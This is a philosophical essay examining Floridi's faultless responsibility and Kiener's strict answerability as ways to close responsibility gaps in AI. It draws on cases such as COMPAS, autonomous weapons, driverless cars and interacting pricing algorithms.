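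The prospect of blame could also make it harder to find out what happened. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises people investigating accidents involving patients not to use the word "cause", because it is strongly associated with blame. Porter and colleagues would keep the word and make clear that it does not imply blame. Under Floridi's default, someone who expects blame merely for being involved has a reason to conceal their involvement, and then nobody can reliably identify the network.

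Advance notice seems to justify holding people responsible mainly by putting them at fault if they ignore it, which is a problem for faultless responsibility that Floridi does not consider. If the herders have heard the announcement, can see the grass thinning, and still leave all their sheep where they are, they are at fault in the ordinary way, because they knew the risk and could have reduced it. If they could not have foreseen or avoided the damage, the announcement gave them nothing to act on and did little to make it fair to hold them responsible.

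A person who has had fair warning is sometimes not at fault. They may know that an activity is risky, have good reason to do it anyway, take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm.

### Kiener on answering for harm

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed the regret of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses the case to defend what he calls strict moral answerability, which he then applies to harm caused by AI. In his account, a person is answerable if others can intelligibly ask her to give her reasons for what she did. They can do so if she caused a harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver meets both conditions, since all drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents.

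The child's parents may therefore demand an answer, and the driver must give one. He has to acknowledge his part in the death, explain why he acted as he did, and assure them that he took care. The answer can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Sometimes an apology is enough. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer even if they already know that he was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

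Kiener's argument starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach today and doesn't, even with a good excuse, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener asks what the next best thing is for the driver. Shrugging off the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be callous and would wrong the victim's parents again by showing disrespect. Answering to them avoids this. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes, though he accepts that the argument is not conclusive.

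Kiener's argument is weakest where it applies Gardner's principle to the driver. The principle covers reasons that a person has *not* acted on, but the driver took all the care anyone could expect of him. Kiener replies that the driver still fell short in another sense, because his precautions did not achieve their purpose. A critic could say that this was bad luck and that the driver met all his obligations. Other views also explain why shrugging would be wrong. David Enoch, whose view Kiener discusses, holds that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but ought to *take* responsibility for it. Kiener's account does have the advantage of explaining why the parents can demand an answer from the driver and not from any passer-by who saw the accident.

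The driver can avoid blame by proving that he was careful, but he still has a duty to answer. Under strict liability, as Kiener describes it, such proof makes no difference. If the driver answers that he was looking at his phone, blame may be appropriate. Kiener wants people to ask for an explanation before deciding whether to blame someone.

This would remove the conflict in Floridi's account, but it would mean giving up his definition of responsibility. It would also ease the difficulty over full and partial responsibility. For Kiener, a person is either answerable or not, however small her contribution, but a larger contribution may give her a stronger duty to answer. People would also have less reason to hide their involvement and more reason to take care, since showing that they took care would help them. But having to explain themselves may deter people less than the prospect of blame.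 Kiener says that the practice would encourage diligence, but like Floridi he offers no evidence about behaviour.

Kiener's condition also requires an obligation, which Floridi's default does not. A person does not meet the condition if their harmless act combines with others in a way that no one had a duty to guard against. Kiener presents the condition only as sufficient, however, so that person could still be answerable on other grounds. Floridi's public announcement might create the obligation, since he intends it to put all the agents in charge of the outcome. A herder who accepts at the village meeting that he must help protect the pasture would then owe the village an explanation if the grass died despite his care, but he would not have to accept blame.

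## What the proposal offers on responsibility gaps in AI

Unlike a herder, who can at least say what he did and why, the makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to explain its behaviour and may have been unable to predict it. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

People usually hold the operator responsible for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer if it does not. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this division is fair because each party answers for what it could control. The operating manual tells the operator what to expect, which gives him control over the machine.

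A machine that keeps learning has no such fixed specification. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings while in use and that nobody could have predicted the delay. More testing would not have solved the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to answer for everything it does, and that holding someone responsible anyway would be unjust. This is the responsibility gap, and he does not think giving up the machines is a realistic way to avoid it.

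A responsibility gap can arise with the lift even if it has only one manufacturer and one owner. The Therac-25 machine learned nothing, but responsibility for its overdoses was hard to assign because many people had contributed to them. An AI system can combine many contributors with unpredictable behaviour. Floridi deals directly with the many contributors. His default also covers unpredictable behaviour, since ignorance exempts no one, but only because he drops the condition that created the gap. Matthias's complaint was that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. Floridi's proposal does not give anyone that control, so the objection that it is unfair applies to the lift's manufacturer as much as to the herders.

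### How much of the harm is unpredictable

The gap may be smaller than Matthias thinks. Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Suppose it examines 10,000 healthy people and wrongly reports cancer in 2% of them. Nobody can predict which people will get a false report, but the clinic knows to expect about 200 and can send the flagged samples to a specialist elsewhere before anyone starts treatment. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But the usual conditions for responsibility don't require a guarantee. A clinic that knew the figure and could easily have arranged a second opinion, but didn't, would be at fault in the ordinary way.

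According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven also look for responsibility in earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink too much. They want designers to set up AI systems so that investigators can trace any outcome to at least one person who understood the system well enough to answer for it. Their requirement is weaker than Floridi's default, and it keeps knowledge as a condition of responsibility. It does not help when nobody could have expected the kind of harm that occurred, which is where faultless responsibility adds the most.

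### Designers, regulators and users

Taddeo and Floridi (2018) applied the proposal to AI in a short article in *Science*. They observe that the effects of AI often result from countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware. They argue that ethical theories that judge individuals by their intentions were not designed for such cases, and that faultless responsibility suits AI better because it distributes moral responsibility among designers, regulators and users. They expect this approach to nudge everyone involved towards responsible behaviour.

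Taddeo and Floridi do not work through a case, and they state the model more strictly than Floridi had two years earlier. They separate responsibility from both an agent's intentions and its ability to control the outcome. In 2016 Floridi had accepted that the first three boats on the Merwede bore no responsibility, because it was much harder for them to put things right. Many users of AI are in a similar position.

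Taddeo and Floridi say that COMPAS, a system used in American parole decisions, discriminated against African-American and Hispanic men. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges did not fully understand how a risk-assessment algorithm of this type calculated its scores, partly because the method was proprietary. Under Floridi's default, the judge who relied on the score, the company that designed the software and the officials who approved it would each be fully responsible for the discrimination. But a company that sells such a tool without checking it for racial bias is already at fault, and a judge who relies on a score she can't explain may be too. Faultless responsibility would make a difference only if they had all taken reasonable care and the discrimination had happened anyway.

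If every contributor is fully responsible by default, blaming a pilot for an accident does not excuse the people who designed the controls. This is a clear advantage because the press and the public tend to blame the nearest pilot or maintenance worker for the failure of a system that person barely controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish calls human operators in this position a "moral crumple zone".

It is less certain whether the default would make people more careful. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, which had an automatic system for tracking aircraft and missiles, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two other warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not challenge the Vincennes because they thought its sophisticated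 equipment gave its crew information that the other ships lacked. A warning that they would share full responsibility might have made the captains speak up. It might also have changed nothing, because they had trusted the equipment rather than knowingly ignored a risk.

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci describe an "active responsibility gap", in which the people who design, control or use a system are not sufficiently aware of their duty to minimise harm, or are not able or motivated to fulfil it. Floridi's proposal fits this gap better than it fits the one Matthias described. It gives people a motive to minimise harm and, if someone announces it properly, makes them aware of what others expect, but it does not make them more able to prevent harm.

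The strength of the motive also depends on what contributors stand to lose if they are held responsible. The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the gap requires taking on the big technology companies and people whose wealth lets them disregard the rules. Treating all contributors equally by default does not address that difference in power, so even if a large company and one of its customers are both fully responsible, perhaps only the customer will worry about it.

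### Objections from the debate on autonomous weapons

Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, object that faultless responsibility requires identifying the network behind an action. This is difficult in practice, and Floridi concedes that it may sometimes be impossible. So many people and programs shape a weapon's behaviour that investigators may be unable to work out which of them mattered, and a state may keep the relevant records secret. Default responsibility would then apply to nobody, or only to those whose involvement became known.

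These critics also object that a scheme closes little of the gap if it does not aim to blame or praise anyone. If a weapon kills the wrong people, the survivors may want more than an assurance that the next one will work better. Floridi's conflicting statements about blame make it hard for him to reply. The gap in blame remains if the agents are not open to blame, but if they are, people may blame those who neither intended nor foresaw the harm, which the critics consider unjustified.

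Applied to weapons, Floridi's default would hold both commanders and developers fully responsible unless they could show grounds for exemption, so nobody would have to measure their contributions first. Discussions of weapons sometimes wrongly present the faultless approach as apportioning blame between them according to how much each contributed.

The critics propose that people accept responsibility in advance, in what they call a moral gambit. An officer who deploys a weapon knows that it may do something nobody predicted, hopes that it won't, and agrees to take the blame personally if it does. She must agree voluntarily, so nobody can order her to make the commitment, and it cannot come automatically with her rank. She also needs good information about the weapon, so the armed forces should buy systems whose workings people can understand and keep records of how they were developed. The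 critics expect designers and developers to make the same commitment.

The critics allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, such as those meant to disable equipment or incapacitate people. With a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives, and her willingness to take the blame would not make that acceptable. This limit is harder to apply than it looks because it depends on the weapon's purpose, and a weapon meant to disable a lorry can still kill the driver. The critics accept that precautions can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

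The moral gambit brings back much of what Floridi removed. The officer knows that she doesn't know what the weapon will do, and she freely takes the risk. Blaming her is therefore easier to justify than blaming a commuter who never agreed to anything. But if she makes the commitment and the developers refuse to, she may take the blame for their work.

A sceptic might doubt that armed forces would hold her to her promise. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished no one. If officers expect similar leniency, they risk little by accepting responsibility. But strict enforcement could deter officers from using a weapon even when it would save lives. Drug regulators face a similar incentive, since the public blames them for approving a dangerous drug but seldom for deaths while a good one awaits approval. Lax enforcement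 and excessive caution could also undermine Floridi's default, which people cannot decline, unlike the gambit.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it. After a fatal crash involving a driverless car, the people responsible might include software engineers, testers, regulators, safety consultants, the designers of the car's display and the person using the car. All of them had some duty to guard against crashes, and each may have contributed to this one.

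In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer programs a driverless car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet, trusting the car to compensate. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that both people are answerable for the whole crash, because each helped cause a single event that cannot be divided into the engineer's part and the owner's.

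Floridi would also make both of them responsible for the whole crash. He and Kiener agree, too, about an engineer whose faulty backup system would have caused a crash if something else had not caused it first. Kiener excuses her because her system did not cause the crash, and Floridi exempts agents who can show that they were not involved.

Kiener acknowledges that, given this abundance, holding everyone answerable is impractical and singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Floridi's default raises the same difficulty, and more is at stake if responsibility includes being open to blame. But the selection need not be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to approach people with a higher degree of responsibility first, so the victims' families could start with whoever contributed most.

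Who contributed most depends on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, someone who could have caused the crash alone contributes more than someone whose action was enough only in combination with another's. If causing means making a difference to whether the crash happens, the order reverses, because either person could have prevented the crash by acting differently when both contributions were necessary, but neither could when each was sufficient alone.

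Someone could also volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener suggests that a person who declares herself responsible permits others to hold her answerable, so they no longer single her out unfairly. This resembles the moral gambit, except that for Kiener she was already answerable, so her declaration does not create responsibility from nothing.

People who want someone to blame may feel that this misses the point of the gap. Kiener replies that they need to explain what blame would add once society has a fair and workable practice of making people answer for harm. If the answers show that nobody was at fault, an honest account and an acknowledgement of the harm may be all anyone can fairly demand.

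### Whether a machine can be responsible

Kiener's list contains only people, whereas Floridi allows artificial agents to be responsible if they regulate their own actions, interact with their surroundings and learn. In 2004 Floridi and Sanders used much the same conditions to decide whether a program was accountable, but they did not call it responsible because they thought responsibility also required the right intentions. By 2016 Floridi no longer required intention, so these conditions were enough for responsibility.

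Floridi leaves one of the most interesting cases, responsibility for the mistakes of Wikipedia's bots, for another article. He describes the bots as able to make decisions without human intervention and learn from their environment, though people program them and can switch them off. He writes that responsibility for their mistakes is clearly a matter of distributed actions. Taddeo and Floridi do not settle the question either. They include software and hardware among the things that jointly produce an outcome, but name only designers, regulators and users when they distribute the responsibility.

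Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents. A moral zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just as a person would but feels nothing. Véliz thinks it could not be a moral agent, because a being that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it. If a zombie is standing on someone's foot and steps off when she says it hurts, it is doubtful that her pain was its reason for moving. Véliz thinks algorithms are in the same position. They can act without human help, but so can a tornado, so this ability does not make them moral agents.

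Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, but people now argue with language models every day, and the models sometimes change their answers or refuse a task. This does not undermine her main argument, because a system could do all of it without feeling anything. A functionalist, who thinks that being a moral agent means acting like one, would still reject her claim that moral agency requires feeling.

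Véliz also worries that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Deborah Johnson, that treating computers as moral agents disconnects them from the people who create and use them. This objection is weaker against Floridi's 2016 proposal. Each agent is fully responsible by default, so adding a program to the network does not reduce anyone else's responsibility, and a company could not excuse itself by blaming its software.

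Adding the program to those held responsible may not achieve much. As Véliz points out, locking a robot in a cell would only be for show if the robot did not value its freedom. People can retrain or delete a harmful program without holding it responsible, just as they replace worn brakes without holding the brakes responsible. Calling the program responsible would add something if the program could anticipate the consequences of being held responsible and behave better as a result, which is how Floridi hopes people will react.

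Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, describe a kind of responsibility that does not depend on feeling. They build on Taddeo and Floridi's article and on Daniel Dennett's view of responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour. On their account, a machine can share in that role without consciousness or free will if people delegate tasks to it and build ethical constraints into its decisions. For example, a financial trading program might seek the highest profit subject to conditions on where the money comes from and where it goes. Humans would keep ultimate responsibility for the whole system.

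Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues disagree with Véliz partly because they use "responsibility" differently. They mostly mean being in charge of a task, while Véliz denies that an algorithm can be answerable. A trading program could be in charge of checking where money comes from without being open to blame if stolen money got through. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues also differ from Floridi, because they treat responsibility as a matter of degree and give humans the final share.

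### When programs interact

Floridi introduced distributed morality with groups of interacting agents in mind, not all of them human. Suppose two online pharmacies sell the same medicine for £10 and let software set their prices. One program charges 30% more than the other shop's latest price, because its shop delivers faster. The other charges 1% less than its competitor's latest price. Either rule is harmless if the competing price doesn't change. Together they multiply the price by 1.3 × 0.99 = 1.287 in each round, and after ten rounds the medicine costs about £125.

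If patients then go without the medicine, two harmless rules have together caused serious harm. Both programs follow fixed rules, so they fail Floridi's condition that a responsible agent must be able to learn. His default would still apply to the shops' owners, the programmers and perhaps the company that runs the website. If the programs had learned their pricing rules from experience, they might be responsible too, but the patients would still need someone to cap the price, which either owner could do.

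With thousands of programs, it might be impossible to work out whose rules mattered. One alternative is to hold the whole group liable, much as the law treats a company. Floridi rejects this for his own scheme and relies on the individual agents to restrain themselves and each other. That may work for the owners, but it would work for the programs only if someone had built them to respond to the prospect of being held responsible. In a group made up mostly of programs, a penalty on the group, paid by the people who profit from it, might therefore prevent more harm.

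Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues suggest having AI systems monitor other AI systems, because machines operate too fast for people to supervise. A monitor could have alerted the pharmacies' owners after a round or two. But the monitor would be another agent, and if it missed the rising price, anyone applying Floridi's procedure would have to decide whether that failure counts as helping to cause the harm.
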